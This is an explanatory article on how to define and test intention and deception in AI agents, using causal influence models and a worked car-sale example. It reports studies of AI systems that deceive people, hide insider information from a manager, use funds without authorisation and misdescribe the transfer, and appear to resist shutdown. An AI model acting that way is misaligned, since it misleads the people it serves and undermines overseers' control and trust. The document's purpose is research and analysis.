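# Locating an AI agent's decision and observation variables inside a neural network

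## Intention and deception as formal definitions over chosen variables

In a model of an AI agent, a *decision variable* is one whose value the modeller treats as the agent's choice, and an *observation variable* is one whose value the agent has available when it chooses. Researchers use both to try to define precisely what it means for an AI system to intend an outcome or deceive a person. Their definitions apply to a causal model, a diagram of variables and arrows, in which somebody has already marked the decisions and observations. These are easy to mark for a chess program, where the observation is the board position it receives and the decision is the move it returns.

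The decision is harder to locate in a neural network that writes text. The network computes many intermediate numbers from its input and produces one word at a time, building up a message or a long series of messages and actions. Modellers have treated the decision as the single word, the whole message, the general rule behind all the messages, or the numbers inside the network. This choice can affect whether a system is judged to have deceived someone, most visibly when it makes a false statement and corrects it a few sentences later.

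### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, roughly a word or part of one, that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller probabilities for "your" and "that". A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", the network runs again with "all" added to the text and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the routine draws an end token or the text reaches a length limit. Some systems always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random.

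Each run of the network is a *forward pass*. The network converts every token in the text to a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds two terms to the vector at each position (*From Directions to Cones*, 2025). The layer computes the attention term from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and the feed-forward term from the vector at that position alone. The vector at a given layer and position is an *activation*. After the last layer, the network multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them so that they sum to 1. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layers as a series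 of additive updates, each refining the output of earlier layers.

A forward pass is ordinary arithmetic, so the same text gives the same probabilities, and chance enters only when the sampling routine draws a token. At each step, the network's input contains the operator's instructions, the user's words and every token the system has produced so far, so each output token becomes part of the input at the next step.

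No part of a neural network's computation is labeled as the decision. To write a 500-token reply, a network with 80 layers computes 500 probability distributions, draws a token from each, and produces about 40,000 activation vectors, not counting those for the prompt.

### Causal influence models

A *causal influence model* is a causal graph with three kinds of variables. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agent chooses, and utility variables score the result. (The literature also uses the names "causal influence diagram" and "structural causal influence model".) An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. If the second is a decision, the arrow means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it chooses.

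Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the last point into a definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The observables at a decision are exactly the variables with an arrow into it, and every other variable is latent at that decision. Their example is a weather reporter, an AI system that answers questions from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. These three measurements have arrows into the answer. Sunshine influences the measurements but has no arrow into the answer, so the system can only infer it, not observe it. Better instruments change the graph. For example, Johann Galle in effect added an arrow into his own decision when he pointed a telescope at Neptune in 1846.

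*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller mathematical version that the definition of intention needs. Each variable in the graph has its own random background variable. Every variable except the decision also has a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and its background variable. A *setting* assigns a value to every background variable. The agent supplies the decision's function, its *policy*, which maps what it observes to what it does. A setting and a policy together determine the value of every variable in the model. The agent's expected utility is its total utility averaged across settings, weighted by their probabilities.

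Policies in this framework are deterministic, but a language model samples its tokens at random. We can still represent such a model by giving the agent a private random seed as an additional background variable, which makes the randomness in sampling part of the setting.

### Intention

Machine-learning researchers often avoid the word "intend", or soften it to "acts as if", because no agreed definition fits their systems. Ward and colleagues define one sense of the word, the intention *with which* an agent acts. Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

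In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if the money were certain to arrive anyway. So Bob intended to get the payout, and the loss of the car was a foreseen side effect. The test also counts means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were guaranteed.

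Two complications make the full definition more elaborate. First, people act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, and no single one of these reasons would have been enough. The test must therefore let a modeller fix a set of outcomes together. Second, outcomes depend partly on luck. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, but in some settings the signal fails and a submarine enters the minefield by chance. The spy did not intentionally cause the outcome in those settings, so the modeller must be able to fix an outcome in some settings and not in others.

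Write π for the policy that the agent follows and π′ for a *reference policy*, an alternative that it could have followed. The agent *intentionally causes* an outcome O in a setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a collection W of settings for each variable in Y (with e among those for O), such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi}\mid W}\Big]$$

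and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. On the left is the expected utility of what the agent actually does. On the right is the expected utility of the reference policy in an altered world, where the variables in Y take, in the settings W, the values that they would have had under π. If the inequality holds, the alternative would have been at least as good once those outcomes were secure, so securing them was the agent's reason for not choosing it.

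If the set did not have to be the smallest one that satisfies the inequality, a modeller could fix every variable in the world, satisfy the inequality trivially and declare every side effect intentional. Because it does, an agent intends nothing relative to a reference policy that is already as good as its actual one, since the empty set then satisfies the inequality.

This happens in one of the paper's examples. A recommender system earns 1 whenever a user watches, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste, which is equally likely to be comedy or drama. Showing addictive content earns 1 on average, and so does matching the user's taste. Compared with each other, neither policy intentionally causes the user to watch. A third policy always shows comedy and earns 0.5 on average. Guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would raise the comedy policy's average to 1, so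 relative to it, the addictive policy intentionally causes watching when the user prefers drama. The reference policy is an input to the definition, and a careless choice can make an intention disappear. Whatever the reference policy, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome it cannot influence.

The inequality requires the agent's utility function and, strictly speaking, the agent's own picture of the world, because intentions depend on beliefs. Nobody can read either off a trained network with confidence. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural version, which treats the agent as a rule that returns a policy for every altered version of the environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs, as before, to the smallest set that has the required effect, which here means that fixing the set makes the agent change its policy. This version needs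 neither a utility function nor a reference policy.

They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which one agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end, so it had not been going there for the coin. An agent trained with the coin in varying positions did change course. They also tried the test on GPT-4 by editing its prompts.

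The two versions provably agree under strong assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy under every possible change to the environment, and it must depart from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. The behavioural test also requires assuming that the observer and the agent use the same causal model. Ward and colleagues say they do not know how far language models meet the optimality condition.

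### Belief and deception

Deception involves a second party, the *target*, so the model must contain that party's decision and utility too. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give a compact statement of the definitions for this case. Belief, like behavioural intention, comes down to conduct. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. The agent *deceives* the target about a proposition when three conditions hold:

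- the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
- the agent does not believe the proposition.

None of the conditions mentions a false statement, so an agent can deceive with true sentences or by leaving something out, as Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) note in their restatement of the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. They also point to a gap in the behavioural notion of belief. If an agent would act the same way whether a proposition were true or false, no observer can identify its belief about it. Such an agent counts as not believing the proposition, which is weaker than believing it is false.

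The formal definition also differs from the ordinary one in what a deceiver must intentionally cause. On the traditional account, which Sahbane and colleagues also quote, a deceiver intentionally causes a false *belief*. Under the formal conditions, the deceiver intentionally causes a *decision*, and the false belief only has to be present. This makes the definition testable, since decisions are variables in the model. However, it also means that a person who has no decision in the model cannot count as deceived, however badly misled they are.

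### A constructed example: the one-message car sale

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An assistant sells used cars on behalf of a dealer. A car is faulty with probability 0.1. The assistant observes the car's condition and sends one message, either "sound" or "faulty". The buyer sees only the message and buys unless it is "faulty". The assistant gains 1 for each sale and 0 otherwise. The buyer gains 1 for buying a sound car or turning down a faulty one, and 0 otherwise.

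The assistant's policy is to say "sound" every time. The buyer's trust is still reasonable, because buying after hearing "sound" yields 0.9 on average, while declining yields 0.1. The assistant makes a sale in both settings, one with a sound car and one with a faulty car, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose the reference policy is honest, so the assistant says "sound" of sound cars and "faulty" of faulty ones. The honest assistant loses the sale whenever the car is faulty, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If we fix the buyer's decision to "buy" in the faulty setting only, the honest assistant makes that sale too, and its expected utility rises to 1. The inequality then holds, since 1 ≤ 1. If we fix nothing, the honest assistant's expected utility stays at 0.9 and the inequality fails. Fixing the decision in both settings also satisfies the inequality,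 but it is not the smallest choice. The assistant therefore intentionally causes the sale in the faulty setting but not in the sound one, where an honest assistant would have sold the car anyway.

In the faulty setting the buyer buys, as they would if they had observed that the car was sound. They would decline if they had observed the fault. The buyer therefore believes that the car is sound, and this belief is false. The assistant does not share it, because the assistant observes the car's condition and an agent cannot hold a false belief about something it observes directly. All three conditions hold, so the assistant deceives the buyer. In the sound setting the same policy produces the same message, but the buyer's belief is true, so there is no deception. Deception therefore depends on both the policy and the setting, and a modeller cannot identify it from the message "sound" alone.

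The answer about the sale depends on using honesty as the reference policy. The assistant has only two other deterministic policies, and using each as the reference leads to a different answer.

| Reference policy | Expected utility | Settings in which the assistant intentionally causes the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | Faulty car |
| Always "faulty" | 0 | Both |
| Reversed: "faulty" of sound cars, "sound" of faulty ones | 0.1 | Sound car |

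If the reference policy always says "faulty", the assistant counts as intentionally causing every sale, which is sensible because it sells good cars by saying "sound" too. It counts as deceiving in the same cases as it does with the honest reference policy, because the buyer's belief is false only when the car is faulty. If the reversed policy is the only reference, the deception goes undetected, because that policy also calls faulty cars sound. An assessor who wants to know whether a system is lying should include the honest policy among the references.

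The example also shows why the theorem linking the two versions of intention includes a rule about strictly higher utility, which settles ties. With the sale guaranteed in the faulty setting, the honest policy and the actual policy both earn 1, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either. If it kept saying "sound" out of trained habit, it would satisfy the inequality but fail the behavioural test, which requires a visible change of policy.

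A tie does not arise in the war game that Sahbane and colleagues use, which has much the same structure. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. An enemy who sees only that choice attacks if the army retreats. The army gains 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak army is to retreat. Always defending earns 2.9 on average. The honest policy, under which a weak army retreats, earns 2.8. Guarantee that the enemy will not attack a weak army, and honesty earns 3.0, strictly more than 2.9, so the army would visibly switch. When it is weak and defends, it deceives the enemy about its strength. (At the final condition the paper's own walk-through names the proposition "weak", where the definition requires "strong".)

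Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that runs the check by going through every setting. It is exact for games of this size. They warn that it may become intractable for larger problems, and a language model's settings include the random draw of each token.

### What the definitions take as given

Both calculations began from a finished model. Before any inequality applies, somebody has to supply the following:

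- **The decision variable.** In the car sale it was the whole message, a choice between two words. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to models with a single decision and leave several decisions to future work. For a system that emits hundreds of tokens, a modeller has to say what the single decision is.
- **The observation variables.** The arrow from the car's condition to the message is what makes the honest policy available. Delete the arrow and the assistant can only say the same thing about every car.
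- **The target's decisions.** The buyer had one, to buy or not. Give the buyer a second decision, such as whether to return the car after a later message admits the fault, and the assistant's effect on the first decision no longer settles what it intends about the second.

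## The view that each output is a decision

The simplest option is to treat the system's output as its decision. The buyer in the car sale acted on the word "sound" and never saw the assistant's token probabilities or activations. A chatbot can intentionally affect the person it talks to only through its text, and an agent that can also run commands can intentionally affect the world only through its text and commands.

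Outputs are also easy to study. Anyone can record them, and where a developer gives access to the token probabilities, an experimenter can see how close the system came to writing something else. An experimenter can also swap one output for another and observe the effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports such a test on single sentences. The experimenters interrupted a model's written reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. They kept the 201 cases in which this was not the move the model went on to make. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, its preference always switched to the inserted move. At a probability of 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. A sentence in the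 text is therefore a cause of later moves. Intention also requires that the system would have produced the sentence for the sake of that effect.

Finally, a modeller who works with outputs doesn't need a theory of how the network works inside. The behavioural test of intention compares what a system does in two situations, and a similar approach works for belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. They find this description useful for highly capable models.

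### Which outputs count as actions

The view leaves open how much output makes up one decision. Researchers who train language-model agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to a reward, must settle this to define an action, and papers from 2025 and 2026 define it differently.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) describes a widely used formulation in which each action is one token. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts this with a sequence-level formulation, in which the action is a complete sentence or turn and answering a single question is one choice. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an action is an assistant output, a string of tokens such as a tool call (a command to outside software) or a final response.

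Other papers separate the agent's commands from the reasoning it writes first. *TRCA* (2026) defines the action as the complete command sent to the environment, "not a single token", and gives the reasoning tokens no credit for its result. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) also uses "action" only for operations that face the environment. By contrast, *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists reasoning, reflection and memory as possible actions, alongside tool calls.

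*Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition, treating every generated token that conditions later computation or interaction as an action decision. For a language model, this includes the reasoning and even the formatting around a command.

Suppose an agent takes three turns, and in each it writes 200 tokens of reasoning followed by a 20-token command. The definitions then give these counts:

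| Unit of action | Number of actions | Is the reasoning part of an action? |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 660 | Yes |
| Whole turn | 3 | Yes |
| Command only | 3 | No |

The researchers chose these units to spread rewards sensibly or to reduce computing costs, so their disagreement is not evidence about where an agent "really" decides. But the choice of unit affects what an assessor would examine. A plan to mislead someone that appears only in the reasoning is a series of actions under the first choice of unit and no action under the last.

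The token and turn descriptions give any reply the same probability. If a two-token reply has a first token with probability 0.5 and a second with probability 0.4 given the first, the reply has probability 0.2 under both descriptions. But an agent that chooses a token can only vary that token, with everything before it already fixed, while an agent that chooses a turn could have written a different reply from the start. Intention depends on a comparison with alternatives, so splitting one message into many decisions can change whether the agent counts as having intended something.

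### Three tests on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues treat the whole message as the agent's decision. Their model of a chat has four variables: the prompt the agent observes, the message it chooses, the human's response, and the agent's utility, which the response determines. To test whether GPT-4 intends an outcome, they record its reply to a scenario, then rewrite the scenario so that the outcome is already secure and record its reply again. They take a meaningful change in the reply as evidence that GPT-4 intended the outcome.

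In one test, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 says yes, chew a regular-strength aspirin unless you are allergic. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user seek medical help, because it stopped urging this once help was coming. But the added sentence also shows that the user has acted sensibly, which might make medical advice seem safer to give. The test has no comparison prompt that could separate these explanations.

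In the "banana" game, the experimenters instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asks what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit and invites the user to guess. If the user's question already mentions a banana, GPT-4 agrees that it is a great choice and drops the hints. If the question mentions an apple instead, GPT-4 approves of the apple and then goes back to hinting, so it was not simply reacting to the name of a fruit. The definition counts "banana" as an intended outcome and "apple" as an unintended one. Because the goal came from the prompt, the test concerns whether GPT-4 pursued a goal it was given, not whether it had one of its own.

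The last test adds an intermediate step. GPT-4 learns that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it has to write out its reasoning. It writes that it needs "monkey" first, and hints at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user says "monkey", it tries to get them to say "banana". Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the intermediate step too, as a means to its goal.

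This is weaker evidence than the apple comparison. The prompt spelled out the plan that GPT-4 then wrote down, and the experimenters did not rerun the opening with "monkey" already said. The change came in a second message of the same conversation, while their formal definition covers a single decision.

All three tests show only one reply for each prompt. If GPT-4 hinted at bananas in half its replies, whatever the user said, the pattern in the banana game (hint, no hint, hint) would appear by chance one time in eight. Ward and colleagues question their own result from a fourth test, on translation, because the rewritten prompt may have changed what GPT-4 recognised in the text.

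### Similar tests on newer models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many studies of AI "scheming" describe models as having beliefs and goals when the findings do not support this. Several later studies use many runs and matched comparisons. Most of them change the situation so that the act no longer helps bring about the outcome, whereas Ward and colleagues guaranteed the outcome. Either change removes the reason to act for a system that acted for the sake of the outcome.

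*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten recent models on office-like tasks in a command-line environment, over 1,680 runs. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that had to keep a cloud service running could take credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval. In two of the conditions, the rules permitted the shortcut, but it was useful in only one of them. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and under 1% when it was not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Blocking the official route raised use of a forbidden shortcut from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

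These results suggest that the models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful. The study scored the final state of files and services, not the wording of replies. According to the study, such behaviour does not reveal a model's underlying goals.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study with over 600,000 samples from 23 models, provides more mixed evidence. The researchers varied 12 features of 11 scenarios. Six were strategic, such as whether a forbidden act would achieve its purpose, and six were not, such as the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. A change in behaviour after an edit to the prompt is therefore weak evidence of intention unless the experimenter also tests edits that should not matter.

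*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing for deception. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B play a trading system that receives a private tip about a merger and trades on it. The models are then asked whether the system received non-public information. Answering "No" hides the tip, but it can mislead the manager, Amy, only if she does not already know about it. When Amy did not know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did. This suggests that the models preferred to hide the tip partly because doing so could mislead her. The effect depends heavily on the question's framing, with differences of 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

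In the same study, telling the trading system to maximise returns made it hide the tip more, even in conditions where hiding it would forfeit the gains. This casts doubt on the obvious inference that the models hid the tip for profit, though Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more controlled counterpart to the monkey step. In a grid world, an agent needed a key to open the door between it and its goal, and it succeeded every time. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a key that opened nothing. The useless key influenced the agent's choice of path. Fetching a key is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the agent fetched it as a means to an end.

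Changing the situation can also rule out an intention. Gemini 2.5 Pro had appeared to resist being shut down during a task, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports that this behavior stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The researchers concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task, not to preserve itself.

Sometimes no single change to the prompt removes a behavior. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose technology was being used to surveil an ethnic minority. The model disclosed concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, and only removing several possible motives together brought it down to about 3%. This resembles Alice's gift to charity, where the test of intention has to fix several outcomes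 at once. Aditya and Gerson also warn that it is hard to know what an edit to a prompt has changed.

### When a changed reply is a changed policy

Ward and colleagues observed changes in replies, although the behavioural definition requires a change in policy. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well the idea of adapting a policy applies to a language model, and for their demonstrations they assume that an output with a different meaning means a changed policy.

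The assumption can fail because the prompt is the chat model's observation. So one fixed policy, such as "hint unless the user has said the word", could produce both replies in the banana game. Ward and colleagues treat the rewritten prompt as a new environment, so a new reply can count as a new policy. But the output alone doesn't show whether the prompt changed the policy or only gave the same policy a new observation.

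Replies to the same prompt also vary with the sampling, and two differently worded replies may amount to the same choice. The newer studies handle the randomness by running each prompt many times. To decide which replies amount to the same choice, a modeller can compare their effects instead of their meanings. Huang and colleagues call two stretches of output "transition-equivalent" if, after any earlier history, they lead to roughly the same task-relevant results. By this standard, "sound" and "no faults found" would be one decision in the car sale, since the buyer buys after either. Checking every possible history is infeasible, so Huang and colleagues use the predictability of the next token after each stretch as a proxy. This suits routine command syntax but is a poor guide to whether two sentences would mislead a buyer equally.

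### Tokens, assertions and chance

A single token seldom states anything true or false. In "The brakes were replaced last year", no word is a lie by itself, and the claim is complete only at the end. Deception in the formal sense does not require a false statement, but a buyer responds to the whole claim, so it is hard to say what the token "brakes" alone was meant to achieve.

One-word answers are the exception, but they raise a different problem. Shkolnikov showed the two models an equipment log and asked whether it recorded more than five warnings. The true answer was "Yes", but the sampling routine could draw "No" even when a model gave "Yes" the higher probability. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. If the decision is the emitted token, the system appears to have chosen a false answer that it had given a lower probability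 than the true one.

A defender of the output view can treat the random draw as part of the setting and ask why the system follows the policy it does. If a "No" comes up by chance, equally often whether or not it would mislead anyone, the system does not produce it for its effect, and the test correctly detects no intention. A single output is then no longer enough to establish intention, so the modeller has to examine the whole distribution of outputs in several situations.

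The natural answer to the problem of meaningless tokens is to treat whole assertions as decisions. Assertions can be true or false, and people respond to them. They do not always coincide with sentences, however. In one of the runs that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined, Gemini 3 Flash moved money without authorisation and then described this as a "finance-approved credit transfer". The falsehood is in a two-word modifier, while the transfer itself was a separate tool call. An assessor who treats only commands as actions would record the transfer and miss the false description. (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that such mismatches do not by themselves establish deliberate deception.)

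Assertions can also be too small a unit. A seller might truthfully say that a car has new tyres, one previous owner and a full service history, but leave out the cracked engine block. Only the message as a whole misleads the buyer.

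## The view that the whole policy is the decision

A modeller can also treat the whole policy, rather than each message, as the agent's decision. The agent then makes only one decision, and everything it writes in any episode follows from that policy, the agent's inputs and chance. The car-selling assistant says "sound" to every buyer because it follows a rule, and a developer who wanted honest messages would have to change the rule.

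The way developers build agents supports this view. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs a network through many episodes, scores the results and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program thus selects a rule for producing messages by its average results. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) describes the standard aim as finding a policy that maximises long-term reward. Developers then usually stop training and deploy the fixed policy, a practice that *Position* (2026) describes and argues against.

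The formal definition of intention also fits this view, since it compares policies by their average utility over all settings. Ward and colleagues restrict the definition to a single decision, but they say this is enough to represent the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over many steps. An agent that acts a thousand times in an episode still has only one policy, so the restriction doesn't limit a modeller who treats the policy as the decision.

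Knowing the policy can also keep an assessor from misreading a single run. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like a cover-up. But the system is just as likely to admit a trade as to hide it, and an assessor can see this only by looking at the rule or at many runs.

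### The adaptation test for agents

If the policy is the decision, something must choose it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

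The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gains 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

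| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that knows about a change to the cheese alone, or to the ice alone, will switch to going left. If both change, the effects cancel and it will keep going right. An experimenter who tested only the last row would wrongly conclude that the mouse does not adapt.

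Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding decisions in a causal model. They give each variable a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its parents in the graph. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, while the mechanisms of its position and of the cheese contain the probabilities 0.75 and 0.9. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change in response.

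Further experiments separate means from ends. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting altogether, so it had been adapting because of the effects of its choice. The procedure therefore marks the choice as the decision and the cheese as the utility. It provably finds the right graph if, among other assumptions, every agent responds optimally to each change, though the result depends on which variables the modeller included.

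The mouse can adapt only to changes that come before it settles on a policy. Kenton and colleagues call these *pre-policy* interventions, and later ones *post-policy* interventions. Suppose the mouse plays the game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in every round, the mouse learns to go left and gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter moves it in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right and has a 30% chance of getting the cheese.

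This distinction also separates what a policy adapts to from what an agent observes. Suppose a human sometimes overrides a robot's actions. When the robot acts, it cannot see whether the human will override it, but training with frequent overrides may still produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier diagram that showed the policy as an ordinary decision with an arrow from the override into it, because a reader could think the robot knows about the override before it acts. They instead treat the policy as a mechanism and reserve arrows into the decision for what the agent observes.

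### Whether a frozen policy is an agent

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave the same way, so it is not an agent under this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally is not an agent once it is frozen.

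In the car sale, the deployed assistant may therefore have no intentions. It would still call faulty cars "sound" even if every buyer were certain to buy. Training selected that policy because it produced sales, and would have had no basis for favoring it if sales had been guaranteed. On this view, intention belongs to the policy and the training process together, which is an odd answer for an assessor who can examine only the deployed assistant.

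A different definition allows frozen policies to have goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) counts a policy as goal-directed if its behaviour would be more probable from an agent pursuing some reward than from a mere device, whether or not the policy can still learn. Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of test considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the lucky rock for an agent.

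Defenders of intention in language models also reply that these models adapt within their context. The network's parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour changes with the text it has received. Ward and colleagues use this to argue that GPT-4 is roughly the kind of adaptive system that their behavioural test requires, though they have doubts about how optimally such models act.

Experiments on learning from rewards give this reply mixed support. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to attempt a task repeatedly, each time showing it all its earlier responses and their numerical rewards. The responses improved as this record grew, and Song and colleagues concluded that the model was optimising the reward.

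In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) flipped, randomised or removed the rewards on four benchmarks with six models, and the models' improvement hardly changed. Prompts that told the models to explore or to reason about the rewards made little difference. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts worked as well as real ones. The models did read the rewards, but the rewards had only a small effect.

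This resembles the mouse experiment, in which a mouse that improved just as much when the experimenter reversed which square was rewarded would not be adapting to the consequences of its choice. The result weakens the claim that models adapt by learning from a record of rewards. It leaves open whether they adapt when someone describes the consequences in words. Such descriptions can matter, since the models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful.

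Even then, as in the banana game, a modeller has to decide whether a new reply means a new policy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that one observer may count any change in output as adaptation, while another may call the same system a fixed function because it always treats the same input the same way. For their tests on GPT-4, Ward and colleagues need a narrow sense of "policy", the way the model behaves after a given prompt. A developer who chooses between trained models chooses a policy in the broad sense, the whole rule from prompts to replies, which no prompt can change.

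### CoinRun

The CoinRun experiments show that a trained policy can depart far from what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to cross a level full of enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but mostly ignored the coin and went to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared.

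Based on these results, Ward and colleagues attribute an intention to get the coin only to the more robustly trained agent. They add that a complete test is infeasible because it would have to check every minimal set of outcomes. Their result shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the default agent to go to the end.

The default agent may not have been quite indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that cannot see the coin would miss it, and their default agent missed it slightly less often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similarly small gap, with a standard agent getting the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. However, Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. An agent that cannot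 recognise the coin cannot pursue it, so its failure to adapt may come from a missing ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns about this problem more generally.

The test also departs from the definition in two ways. First, putting a coin directly in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but doesn't guarantee it, and an agent guaranteed the coin would have no reason to go and collect it. Second, the experimenters moved the coin after training, which is a post-policy intervention. The agents choose their moves from the pixels on the screen, so the robust agent can turn towards a moved coin without any change in its policy.

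Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, then, neither trained agent is shown to be an agent. The training process does pass their test, because it produced a different policy when the experimenters varied the coin's position during training. It was adapting to the coin, since the coin was the only source of reward. Yet the policy from the default training ran past the coin. An assessor who assumed that the deployed policy shared its training process's aim would therefore have been wrong about CoinRun. Similarly, an assistant trained to make sales might have learned to say "sound" for a reason other than making sales, such as that buyers tend to thank it.

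### One deceptive setting condemns the policy

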